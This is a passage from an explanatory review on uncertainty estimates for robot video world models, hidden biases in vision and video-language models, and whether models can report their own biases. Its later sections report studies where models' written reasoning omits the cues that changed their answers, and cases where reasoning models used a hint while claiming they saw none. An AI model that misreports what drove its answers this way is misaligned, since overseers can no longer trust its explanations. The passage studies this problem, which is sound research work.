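Video generators are easier to test in robotics, because a real recording can serve as the right answer. Engineers give a generator, called a world model, the current camera image and a planned sequence of arm movements, and it predicts what the camera will see. If the robot then makes those movements, they can compare the prediction with the recording piece by piece.

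Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, use such recordings to train a confidence estimate called C3. The generator works on a compressed version of the video, made up of many small numerical pieces. A probe, which is a small additional network, reads the generator's internal features and the planned movements. For each piece it predicts the probability that

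|x̂ − x*| ≤ ε

where x̂ is the generated value, x* is the value from the real recording, and ε is the largest acceptable error. The researchers train the probe with proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, which reward honest probabilities. Software then turns the confidences into a heatmap over the video, with uncertain areas in red. This takes one generation instead of S-QUBED's hundred, and it shows where in the picture the problem lies.

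The fixed-scale variant uses a single ε, the continuous-scale variant lets the user choose ε, and the multi-class variant predicts which of several ranges the error falls into. The researchers describe all three as well calibrated on Bridge, a dataset of robot-arm recordings. On DROID, a more varied dataset with several camera views, the continuous-scale variant had an expected calibration error of 0.073.

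Confidence was worse at ranking the errors by size. On Bridge, its correlation with error size was −0.373 for the fixed-scale version and −0.172 for the continuous-scale one, where a perfect ranking would be −1. For the multi-class version, the correlation was positive, so higher confidence went with larger errors. Mei and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples with large errors. When they limited the analysis to ranges up to 0.2, the correlation became −0.130, but this is weaker evidence because they set the limit after seeing the first result.

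Most pieces of a generated video have small errors, so when the error threshold ε is lenient, a probe can be well calibrated just by assigning high confidence almost everywhere, even if it doesn't rank the pieces well. The calibration figure for the continuous-scale version averages over 10 values of ε, some of them lenient.

The researchers also compared C3 with the variation between repeated videos from the same generator. That variation correlated with the error at 0.42, slightly more strongly than C3 did in the same comparison, at −0.36. The signs differ because variation measures uncertainty and C3 measures confidence. C3's advantage is therefore that it saves computation, rather than greater accuracy. Its calibration also depends on how the video is generated. With diffusion forcing, which gives each frame its own noise level, the calibration error rose to about 0.33 because the probe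 became underconfident.

For the test on unfamiliar input, a real robot arm made 50 recorded runs in a toy kitchen, 10 for each of five changes: new background objects, different lighting, more clutter, new target objects or positions, and a gripper with something attached, such as a towel or a plush toy. In the published examples, the heatmaps turn red where the generated video goes wrong. When the arm approaches an unfamiliar skeleton in the background, for instance, the heatmap marks the area around it as uncertain. Under extreme lighting, the generator recolors the scene to look more like its training data, and the heatmap shows the recolored areas in red.

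These pictures are persuasive, but they don't measure how well the probe detects unfamiliar input. Mei and colleagues report no AUROC, no share of unfamiliar runs detected and no false-alarm rate on ordinary runs. They give a calibration diagram for the changed conditions and describe the loss of calibration as very small. They also report a calibration error of 0.0998, but the wording doesn't make clear whether it refers to these runs or to ordinary ones. Even without an alarm for unfamiliar runs, a calibrated probe would be useful because it would mark the parts of the video not to trust. But 50 runs in one toy kitchen cannot show that the probe stays calibrated under other changes.

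The mathematical guarantee that a probe trained to the optimum gives correct probabilities holds only for data like its training data, as the paper acknowledges. *Robotic Video World Models*, a survey from January 2026, reports the same limit for uncertainty methods in video generation generally and calls for guarantees that also hold beyond the training data. But the results on learnability suggest that any such guarantee would need assumptions about what the new footage looks like.

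### When a robot acts on the video

C3 needs real recordings to train its probe, and later work tries to do without them. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated control tasks and computed three warning signals from the model alone:

- **Round trip.** Decode the predicted frame into a picture, encode it again, and measure how much it has changed.
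- **Instability.** Measure how much the predicted frame still shifts during the later steps of generation.
- **Disagreement.** Repeat the prediction from different random starting noise and measure the variance.

Fast scenes raise all three signals, so the researchers divide each one by the amount of motion. On about 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, all three tracked the real prediction error. Disagreement is probably better evidence of ignorance here than with a coin toss, because in most simulated tasks the action largely determines the next frame. Disagreement would still miss some errors. In one of the researchers' examples, the model is given an unfamiliar maze and reconstructs it with the walls of a maze from its training data. Every prediction then starts from the same wrong walls, so the predictions could agree.

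*MEND* (2026) also avoids accuracy labels. It computes confidence from the predicted features using a method based on probability density, so it may have the same weaknesses as density scores. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate model to score each eight-frame chunk of generated video. The training targets come from comparisons with real recordings and a measure of image quality, so blurred but correct predictions could score badly.

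The image quality of a generated video is a poor guide to which action a robot should choose. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) shows a sharp video in which a robot arm reaches its target, but the real arm misses when it carries out the same action. In another video the arm is blurred and ghostly, yet the action chosen from it is the best one available.

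Their method, CURE, does not ask the generator how sure it is. It checks how well the training data cover the robot's decisions. For each alternative action b, it computes

predicted advantage over b − ε × D

Here ε is the model's error in predicting how well actions turn out, estimated on separate clips. D is large when the robot's plan or the alternative relies on actions that are rare in the training data. CURE treats the decision as reliable if the result is above a small negative tolerance for every b. Suppose the predicted advantage is 0.2 and ε is 0.05. If the training data covers the actions well and D is 2, the result is 0.1, which passes. If the actions are rare and D is 10, the result is −0.3, which fails unless the tolerance is very loose.

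Kim and colleagues measured regret, the gap between the chosen action and the best one. In a simulated task of pushing objects around a table, average regret was 0.06 for decisions that passed the check and 0.38 for those that failed. In a simulated robot-arm task, the averages were 0.07 and 0.38. Video quality did not separate good decisions from bad ones. When a decision fails, CURE can also direct the robot to collect clips of the rare actions, which a red heatmap alone does not do. But the check requires training clips with recorded actions and a numerical measure of success, which a robotics team has for its own data but a customer of a commercial video generator usually lacks.

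## Biases that leave a model confident

The kitchen model that labels a spatula as a knife has learned a misleading pattern, and it may be as confident in that label as in a correct one.

Bias here means a systematic error tied to a feature that should not decide the answer. If a model often mistakes spatulas for knives in kitchens but rarely does so elsewhere, the room is affecting its answers. A model that mistakes each for the other about equally often, in kitchens and garages alike, is inaccurate but not biased in this way.

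In static bias, the misleading feature is the scenery. Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, trace this partly to misleading correlations between scenes and movements. Expectation bias occurs when a model reports what is usual instead of what is visible, such as four legs on a dog that has five. Group bias is unequal treatment of people or places. In everyday speech, "bias" often means only group bias, but a model that reports knives in every kitchen is also biased, even though it treats nobody unfairly.

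A model can reasonably use the setting as evidence, but it can still err by giving the visible evidence too little weight. Suppose knives appear in kitchen clips 20 times as often as spatulas, but the shape in the woman's hand is 100 times as likely for a spatula as for a knife. The odds are then 5 to 1 for a spatula. A model that treats the shape as only 10 times as likely for a spatula gets odds of 2 to 1 for a knife.

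### Agreement on the wrong answer

An ensemble gives no warning of an error that all its members share. Suppose every member gives "knife" a probability of 0.99 and "spatula" 0.01. The total entropy is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

Each member's own entropy is also 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is 0. By these scores, the clip is neither ambiguous nor unfamiliar.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, using altered pictures of familiar things, such as a puma with five legs. They put each question to o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times. The models were right only 17.9% of the time, but on average 92.8% of the answers to a question were the same and the models' stated confidence was 91.3%, so repeating the question or asking the models how confident they were would have given little warning of the errors.

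Those tests used repeated runs of single models rather than ensembles, but separately trained models also shared the errors. When five models from three companies counted the legs of altered animals, about 92% of their answers gave the animal's usual number of legs. Even if the other 8% were all on different questions, all five models must have given the same wrong answer to at least 60% of the questions.

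Uncertainty scores can still reveal a bias when the misleading context also makes the clip look unfamiliar. If somebody plays the violin on a baseball field, some members might rely on the field and others on the violin, and their disagreement would raise the mutual information. A distance score might also flag the clip, because the combination is rare. But the model's features may not reflect how odd the combination is, just as the features of dogs and cats overlapped in a network whose training hadn't required it to tell them apart. The spatula clip has no unusual combination to detect, since everything in it belongs in a kitchen.

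### Scenery instead of movement

Researchers need clips in which the setting and the movement suggest different actions to measure static bias. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) used HAT Action Swap, a collection that places a person from one video on the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. It also used Mimetics, the set of out-of-context actions on which Bao and colleagues tested DEAR's debiasing module.

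In the main comparison, each model chose from five labels. For the swapped clips, the labels were the person's action, the action that matches the background, and three random others. Slow-Only is an action classifier, and InternVL3 is a video-language model from 2025. CLIP and SigLIP2, a similar model, received only the middle frame.

| Model | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action | Accuracy on Mimetics |
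|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 (one frame) | 25.5% | 58.9% | 49.0% |
| CLIP (one frame) | 29.3% | 53.7% | 46.8% |
| Slow-Only | 35.8% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.3% | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.7% | 48.4% | 66.6% |

Random guessing would give 20% in each of the first two columns. Every model chose the background's action more often than the person's. The larger InternVL3 was right more often than the smaller one, almost entirely because it chose the three random labels less often. It chose the background's action just as often. Giving InternVL3 more frames reduced background errors, which suggests that seeing the movement helps more than adding parameters.

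How often a model answers from the background instead of the action also depends on the scene. When CLIP chose from 400 actions, it answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of the clips with a weather-forecast background. It never made the corresponding mistake with backgrounds from ballet or clarinet videos. Zhou and colleagues explain that bias is strongest where a background is distinctive and almost always accompanies one action. An average bias rate is therefore a poor predictor of bias in a particular kitchen.

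With all 400 labels available, Slow-Only chose the person's action for 11.7% of the swapped clips and the background's for 26.2%. For the other 62%, it chose neither. Many of these clips apparently confused the classifier, so its confidence may have been low, which would fit the exception for unfamiliar contexts. The paper doesn't report confidence, however.

The background normally helps models recognize actions. In a smaller test with 50 actions, a version of Slow-Only that saw only the person made fewer background errors (2.1%, down from 23.4%), but its accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) treats a loss of accuracy after masking as a sign that a model depends on what the mask hides. However, Kobayashi and colleagues point out that masking severely changes how the frames look,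 so some of the loss may come from unfamiliar input.

Instructions reduced the bias somewhat. Telling GPT-4o mini to consider only the person lowered its background errors by 4.75 percentage points. GPT-4.1 then wrote and revised 20 prompts using feedback from a separate part of the data, and the best of these lowered the errors by 9.85 points.

### Expectations that override the picture

Expectation bias is easiest to test with pictures that change one familiar detail. Vo and colleagues altered pictures of animals, logos, flags, chessboards and other game boards, and also tested optical illusions and patterned grids with one odd cell. The five models they tested correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images. On the altered images, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers were the wrong answers the researchers had predicted from common knowledge.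 Accuracy on animals with an extra leg was 2.1%.

These errors can occur even when the image encoder's output contains information about the extra leg. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The classifier told four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.3% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.7%, no better than chance, because it answered "four" for almost every five-legged animal.

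*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test because it keeps most counts small and changes only one detail in each picture. It has 554 pairs of images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The majority answer from 25 people was right for 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, where 77% of their errors gave the usual count.

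Claude Sonnet 5, a recent model, had the highest accuracy on ordinary images (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, behind the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). Accuracy on ordinary images can't reveal this problem, because a model that remembers how many ears a rabbit has gets the same score as one that counts them.

Models noticed missing parts less often than extra ones. They gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of images with something removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with something added. This would be a serious weakness in a system that checks whether a part has fallen off a machine.

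Telling the models that some images were altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. Reasoning was off in the main test, but turning it on for four open models added only 3.8 points. Alzahrani and colleagues also blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal or object harder to recognize. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, so recognizing the subject seems to help trigger the habit. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference.

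*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports similar drops on another set of altered images, from 78.3% to 46.7% for GPT-5 and from 70.7% to 46.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Showing models a pair of images partly helped many of them.

Newer models have improved unevenly. On Vo and colleagues' images, GPT-5 answered 30.7% of questions correctly overall and 84.7% of those on chess pieces, but only 4.8% of those on animals. Moondream-2B, a far smaller model explicitly trained to count, got 74.4% of the animal questions right. This bias is therefore avoidable, but greater general ability doesn't reliably remove it.

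### Estimating speed without the video

All those tests used still images. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used video to test whether models rely on remembered facts. The benchmark has 3,355 questions about the size, speed or acceleration of objects in 569 videos, and each question includes one real measurement. In an example on the project page, the measurement is the width of a billiard ball, 57.4 millimetres, and the question is how fast the orange ball is moving after one second. If a ball were 20 pixels wide, each pixel would represent 2.87 millimetres, so a speed of 100 pixels per second would equal 28.7 centimetres per second.

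The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by averaging over the same ten error tolerances that Lan and colleagues used. They then repeated 161 of the questions in two altered forms. The first removed the video. The second kept the video but multiplied the supplied measurement by a factor between 0.001 and 700, which multiplies the right answer by the same factor.

| Model | Video and measurement | Measurement only | Video and altered measurement |
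|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

The paper concludes that the models mostly rely on remembered facts, and the results without video partly support this. When the video was removed, GPT-5.1 kept 70% of its score and GPT-5's score rose. But GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 15 points or more, so the video did contribute to their scores.

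The altered measurements are less convincing evidence. The paper reports an 80% loss for most models, but its table shows losses between 13% and 77%. A model that ignored the new measurement and always gave the original correct answer would score only about 1, because that answer is within even the loosest tolerance for just one of the ten factors. The models must therefore have used the altered number at least some of the time. The project page also describes GPT-5.1 doing consistent arithmetic with a car supposedly 5,670 metres long. This part of the test also changes only the text, so it can't show whether a model ignores the video.

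Falling objects provide a better example of expectation bias in video. GPT-5.1 often gave an acceleration close to the textbook value for gravity even when the video implied a different one. The project page gives no figure for how often this happened.

### Home surveillance in 2024

Group bias can be harder to see because each decision may look reasonable on its own. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested three models of that time on 928 videos from Amazon Ring home cameras. Ring users in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York had posted the videos publicly in 2019. Each video showed one person, and annotators recorded the activity, the time of day, and the person's gender and skin tone. They labelled 39.4% of the videos as showing a theft or break-in.

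The models received up to ten frames from each video. In separate prompts, the researchers asked whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called, and they ran each prompt three times. Fewer than 1% of GPT-4's responses, none of Gemini's, and about 12% of Claude's stated that there was a crime. All three models recommended calling the police much more often.

| Model | Recommended police, no crime | Recommended police, crime | Estimated effect of an all-white neighbourhood |
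|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 38.9% | −31 points |
| Gemini 1.0 | 38.5% | 57.9% | −16 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.0% | 46.6% | −9 points (not significant) |

The last column comes from a linear regression that accounts for the activity, time of day, skin tone, gender, and the neighbourhood's income, home prices, home ownership and median age. It compares a neighbourhood where every resident is white with one where none is. The models did not receive the location, so they may have responded to something visible around the front door, but the study doesn't identify what.

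The effect is less certain than it appears from these numbers. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question 81% of the time, so its results cover only 257 videos. Without the adjustments, the pattern reverses for Gemini on videos that showed a crime. It recommended involving the police in 64.7% of responses for majority-white neighbourhoods and 51.8% for the others. The regression also leaves out clothing, objects and facial expressions, and explains at most 37% of the variation in any model's recommendations.

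The study did not measure confidence, but repeating the question would not have exposed the bias. Across three runs, GPT-4's answers differed for only 0.8% of videos, Claude's for 5.4% and Gemini's for 9.9%. Comparing different models would not have exposed it either, because pairs of models disagreed on 30% to 77% of videos, far too many for disagreement to point to a neighbourhood effect.

Darker skin did not make any of the models more likely to recommend calling the police, which surprised Jain and colleagues. They suspect this is because computer-vision researchers have paid so much attention to skin tone, and they warn that standard tests may check only for biases people already expect. In an interview for *AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance* (Zewe, 2024), Calacci adds that a company might test for skin-tone bias and never notice the neighbourhood effect. The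 three models are long out of date, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

### Finding bias from outside the model

If a model's uncertainty doesn't reveal a bias, engineers can look for it by changing the input. In a matched-clip test, they make two versions of a clip that differ in one feature and compare the model's answers. The feature can be one that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the background, or one that should, such as an extra leg.

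Engineers can test whether a model as a whole is biased by using many pairs of clips. Suppose they show a model 200 clips of people using spatulas, each once with a kitchen background and once with a garage background. The model is right only in the garage version for 30 pairs and only in the kitchen version for 10. If the room made no difference, random error should split these 40 pairs about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.2% of the time. The imbalance therefore indicates bias.

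The method can also flag a doubtful answer about a single new clip. Software can replace the clip's background and ask the model the same question again. If the answer changes from "knife" to "spatula", the first answer probably depended on the kitchen, although a clumsy edit could also have caused the change. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence about bias, because the model may have a bias that the edit didn't affect. *QuantiPhy* uses a simpler version that removes the video altogether. If a model gives the same speed without the video, it may not have measured anything, though its answer could still be right.

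Some features cannot be changed without changing others. Jain and colleagues note that a neighbourhood's racial makeup is associated with income and home prices, and that editing the visual details that suggest racial makeup would probably alter other things the model needs. This means nobody can make a matched pair that differs only in the neighbours' race.

Another option is to compare the video model with a classifier given only one frame. If both predict "washing dishes", the video model may have relied on the sink. But one frame is often enough for a correct answer, so agreement doesn't reliably identify errors in individual clips. Suppose static bias causes errors on 50 of 1,000 clips, and the classifier agrees with the video model on all 50 and on 700 of the others. Agreement would flag 750 clips, of which only 50 (6.7%) would be static-bias errors.

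The comparison works better for judging a whole model. Engineers can collect the clips that the single-frame classifier gets wrong and measure the video model's accuracy on those alone. A model that does well overall but badly on this set probably gets many of its right answers from scenery. The set will also contain clips that are hard for other reasons, such as blur, so engineers should check some of the clips by eye.

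Both approaches require somebody to suspect a particular feature. Vo and colleagues automated much of the work of writing tests, but they thought of adding an extra leg to each animal themselves. They had o4-mini list 100 well-known animals and Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one and add the leg, and then they discarded the poor images by hand.

An automated search for groups of failures starts from the errors instead:

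1. Run the model on a large set of clips with known answers.
2. Convert each clip into a feature vector and group similar clips.
3. Look for groups with unusually high error rates.
4. Have a person or another model describe what the clips in each group share.
5. Test that description on new clips.

Suppose a model gets 5% of 10,000 clips wrong, but gets 40 wrong in one group of 200, where about 10 errors would be normal. If the clips in that group all show people cooking outdoors, the engineers have found a weakness they might never have thought to test. The final step matters because a search through hundreds of groups will turn up some that look bad by chance. The search can also miss a bias if the feature vectors don't capture the relevant feature, since the affected clips will then be scattered across many groups.

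This search evaluates the model as a whole, but software can later use the results to warn about single clips. If a new clip falls into the outdoor-cooking group, the software can attach the group's 20% error rate to the answer. That rate describes similar clips and doesn't show that this particular answer is wrong.

The police question has no agreed right answer, so there are no errors to group. Engineers could instead search for groups of similar activities in which the rate of recommendations differs by place. Such a search could have found the neighbourhood effect even if nobody had suspected it, but only if someone had recorded where each video came from.

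## Whether a model can report its own biases

Matched clips and searches for groups of failures take a lot of work, and asking the model would be easier. Suppose that, after calling the spatula a knife, a video-language model adds a remark about scenery. The remark could make any of three claims:

| Remark | What it describes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Models like me often rely on scenery" | Video models in general | Published tests of many models |
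| "I tend to rely on scenery" | This model | Many matched pairs of clips, run on this model |
| "I relied on scenery here" | This answer | The same clip with another background |

The statement "I tend to rely on scenery" may be true of a model and still be copied from a general claim in papers it was trained on. The model might then keep producing the statement after engineers had removed the bias. To count as a report about this model, the statement must also change when the model's tendency changes.

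The remark "I relied on scenery here" is the most useful to the camera's owner because it identifies a specific answer to check. But a model that adds this remark to every answer will be right whenever scenery did decide the answer, so the remark is informative only if the model adds it more often when changing the background would change the answer than when it wouldn't.

### Adding a cue and checking the explanation

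The standard test of a model's stated reasons comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). In one version, a language model first sees worked examples in which the correct answer is always the first option. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits the paper with the founding demonstration that such cues can change a modern language model's answers without appearing in its written reasoning.

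Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use this version of the test:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favors option B.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

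The researchers tested three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For every combination of model, question set and cue, the reasoning did not mention the cue in at least 80% of the switched answers. These rates are approximate, because another language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the cue, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels only 80% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation that omits the cue may be incomplete rather than false. When they sampled 16 explanations per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. The chance of a mention barely rose when the cue was hidden in metadata or consisted of black squares next to an option.

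The argument is fair, but it doesn't help someone who reads only one explanation. If each explanation had the same chance of mentioning the professor, a 13% chance would be enough to reach 90% over 16 samples.

Chua and Evans found in 2025 that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, mention cues more often than other models. But *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes cases where reasoning models used a hint in a question while writing that they saw none. All of these tests used only text.

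### Cues in the picture

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) extended the test to 12 vision-language models. It used 100 questions about which of two marked objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. Each question had one version with a cue favoring the right answer and one with a cue favoring the wrong answer. The textual cues were a written hint, asterisks around an option, and the order of the options. The visual cues were a hint written on the image, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right arrangement.

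GPT-4.1 then judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue, mentioned but dismissed it, or left it out. Models trained without reinforcement learning almost never acknowledged relying on a cue, however much it changed their accuracy. Models trained with it acknowledged this much more often, but less often for visual cues than for textual ones, and they hardly ever mentioned the thicker box or the left-right arrangement. The tests may miss some cases where o4-mini acknowledged a cue, because OpenAI releases only a summary of its reasoning.

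Some models reasoned their way to the right answer and then abruptly switched to the one the cue favored. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest using such contradictions as a warning sign when a model doesn't mention the cue. This would help less with visual cues, where contradictions were less common.

They also tested two biases that nobody had inserted. Waterbirds contains pictures of water birds and land birds, some on the wrong kind of background. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and the task is to say whether the person is blond. Most of the blond celebrities are women, so a model that relies on gender will do worse on blond men and on women who aren't blond. These are the results for five models:

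| Model | Waterbirds accuracy: misleading / matching background | Acknowledged relying on background | CelebA accuracy: atypical / typical people | Acknowledged relying on gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2V 11B | 49% / 97% | 41% | 88% / 94% | 0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 36% / 95% | 94% | 87% / 94% | 0% |
| QVQ-72B | 62% / 96% | 88% | 85% / 93% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 85% / 96% | 87% | 86% / 93% | 0% |
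| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% / 97% | 70% | 87% / 92% | 0% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues think that models mention a cue when it sounds reasonable to rely on it. For example, it is reasonable to use water as a clue when identifying a water bird, but not to call someone blond because of their gender. If they are right, a model might readily report that it expected a knife because the clip shows a kitchen. It would be much less likely to report the biases users would object to most, such as recommending a call to the police because of how a neighborhood looks.

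The high rates for Waterbirds also don't show that the models identified which of their answers depended on the background. The test has no matched pairs showing the same bird on different backgrounds, so it can't measure whether the background changed a given answer. o4-mini acknowledged relying on the background 87% of the time, but its accuracy was only 11 points lower when the background was misleading. If the 87% covers all its answers, most of these acknowledgments were probably about birds it would have classified the same way on any background.

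### Tendencies learned in training

A model might describe its tendencies accurately even if it can't explain individual answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses two studies of this in language models. In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights fairly accurately. Because the weights were random, a model could not have learned them from papers about other models. In 2024, Binder and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model predicted its own behavior better than another model with the same information did.

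This is the best evidence that a model can correctly describe its own tendencies, but it doesn't show that the model observes itself while answering. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have stored facts about themselves during training. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have run through the task to work out what they would do. A stored fact would still be useful to the camera's owner if it stayed correct after further training.

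### Noticing an inserted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic released in 2025, tests whether models have more direct access to their internal states. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when asked about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a numerical pattern for that word. He then added the pattern to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

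With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. The production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Some experimental versions, trained to refuse fewer requests, raised many false alarms. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, which suggests that its correct reports did not just come from a general tendency to say yes.

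Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass this test by detecting that something is unusual, without any specific access to its activations. They added trials without an injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections. Both models still failed to tell the two apart when given a separate option for reporting manipulation through the prompt. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude model that Lindsey used.

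*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that results in open models depend heavily on the prompt, but that some evidence of introspection remains after several controls. Singh and colleagues summarize the paper as arguing that models can detect an anomaly without identifying the concept.

Even if a model could reliably detect that something unusual was happening inside it, this would be of limited use against bias. Unlike an injected concept, which disturbs the model's normal processing, a habit of seeing knives in kitchens is part of that processing, so the model can call the spatula a knife without anything unusual happening inside it.

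These injection tests used only text. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on six vision-language models, which had to report separately what they saw and what thought, if any, had been injected. Only Gemma-3-27B could reliably name injected concepts. When shown a plain gray image, it detected 44.7% of the injections, and in 34.7% of trials it also named the concept correctly without claiming to see it. It raised 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection.

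The rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7% when the picture contained an unrelated object, and it was 1.9% on real photographs. When the prompt asked about injected thoughts before asking what was in the image, the model's success rate on gray images fell to zero.

When the researchers injected a visual pattern where the language model processes the image, Gemma usually didn't recognize that the pattern had been injected. In one version of the test, it reported seeing an object that wasn't there in almost half the trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. The same kind of injection put an absent object into 87% of its captions for real photographs. If a kitchen scene creates an expectation of a knife early enough in processing, a model might report seeing a knife rather than expecting one. This is a guess, because artificial injections may not resemble ordinary expectations. The study used still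 images, and none of the introspection experiments described here used video.

### Removing the cited evidence

A video model can also explain an answer by citing frames, as Gemini did when Ortiz asked it for the range of frames supporting each choice. The cue test can be adapted to these explanations. If the model cites frames 11 and 12 of the kitchen clip as showing a knife, software can remove those two frames and ask the question again, then restore them, remove two others as a control, and ask once more.

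Over many clips, the result is the difference between two rates:

cite gap = share of correct answers lost without the cited evidence − share lost without the control evidence

If removing the cited frames makes 60 of 200 correct answers wrong and removing the control frames makes 20 wrong, the gap is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. A gap near zero means the cited frames mattered no more than the control frames.

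Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) came close to this test in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, but they blacked out parts of frames instead of removing whole frames. They trained small video-language models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, to write their reasoning in steps, each citing a time span and a box within the picture. The models received 16 frames per video. As a control, the researchers blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere on the same frames.

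The researchers used two sets of questions, one about CLEVRER's computer-made videos of colliding objects and one about NExT-QA's everyday videos. In another NExT-QA test, they blacked out the objects the model had named in all 16 frames, along with the cited boxes.

| Videos | What they blacked out | Correct answers lost | Lost in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | The cited boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% |
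| NExT-QA | The cited boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| NExT-QA | The named objects in every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% |

On CLEVRER, the cited boxes clearly mattered more than other parts of the picture. On NExT-QA they made almost no difference, although they would have passed the usual check, which compares each cited box with one from an object detector. The cited boxes matched about 60% of the time, compared with less than 20% for randomly placed boxes. The cite gap stayed close to zero even when every box matched.

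One explanation is that the model could find the same object elsewhere, because the NExT-QA objects were visible in 14 of the 16 frames on average and a citation covered about two. When the cited box was blacked out, the models usually cited another part of the same frame. Training may also have contributed, because it paired the same cited steps with both right and wrong answer options and did not make the answer depend on the box.

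A positive gap shows that a model cited something its answer needed. It doesn't show that the model reached the answer through the reasoning it wrote, since on CLEVRER, models that wrote no reasoning also depended on the relevant objects. It also doesn't show whether the cited evidence would have been enough by itself. Testing that would require keeping the cited parts and removing the rest.

Even so, removing evidence is more informative than checking whether a model's evidence agrees with a person's. *MiniVer-V* (2026), which covers verifying short videos, counts a verdict as faithful if the model's evidence includes at least one item that human annotators considered essential. The model could cite that item and still base its verdict on something else. For still images, *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that altering the visual part of a model's reasoning hardly changed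 its answers, while altering the written part changed them considerably.

The best version of the test for the spatula would black out the object in every frame. If the model still answers "knife" and cites the blade, its stated reason is wrong. Replacing the kitchen with a garage would then help show whether the room caused the answer.

### Training models to admit a bias

The main argument for training is that a model may hold information that it doesn't report by default but might learn to report. On EvOrderBench, for example, five of six models usually still gave an order when they had correctly reported, in a separate query, that only one action was established. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) found signs of an injected concept inside a language model even when the model answered that there was none.

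But training could also teach a model to produce the admission of bias its trainers expect. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reproduces instructions for verbalization fine-tuning, a method it attributes to a 2025 paper by Turpin and colleagues. In this method, a language model receives reasoning that no cue has influenced and makes small edits so that the reasoning reaches the answer a cue favors and names the cue as the cause. Engineers then train a model on the edited text.

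The scripted confessions in this training text show a model how to admit a bias, but they are attached to reasoning that the cue didn't produce. A model could learn from them to mention any cue it notices, whether or not the cue affected its answer. Zaman and Srivastava similarly worry that treating every omission of a cue as unfaithful will encourage developers to train models to mention the cue instead of accurately describing what drove the answer.

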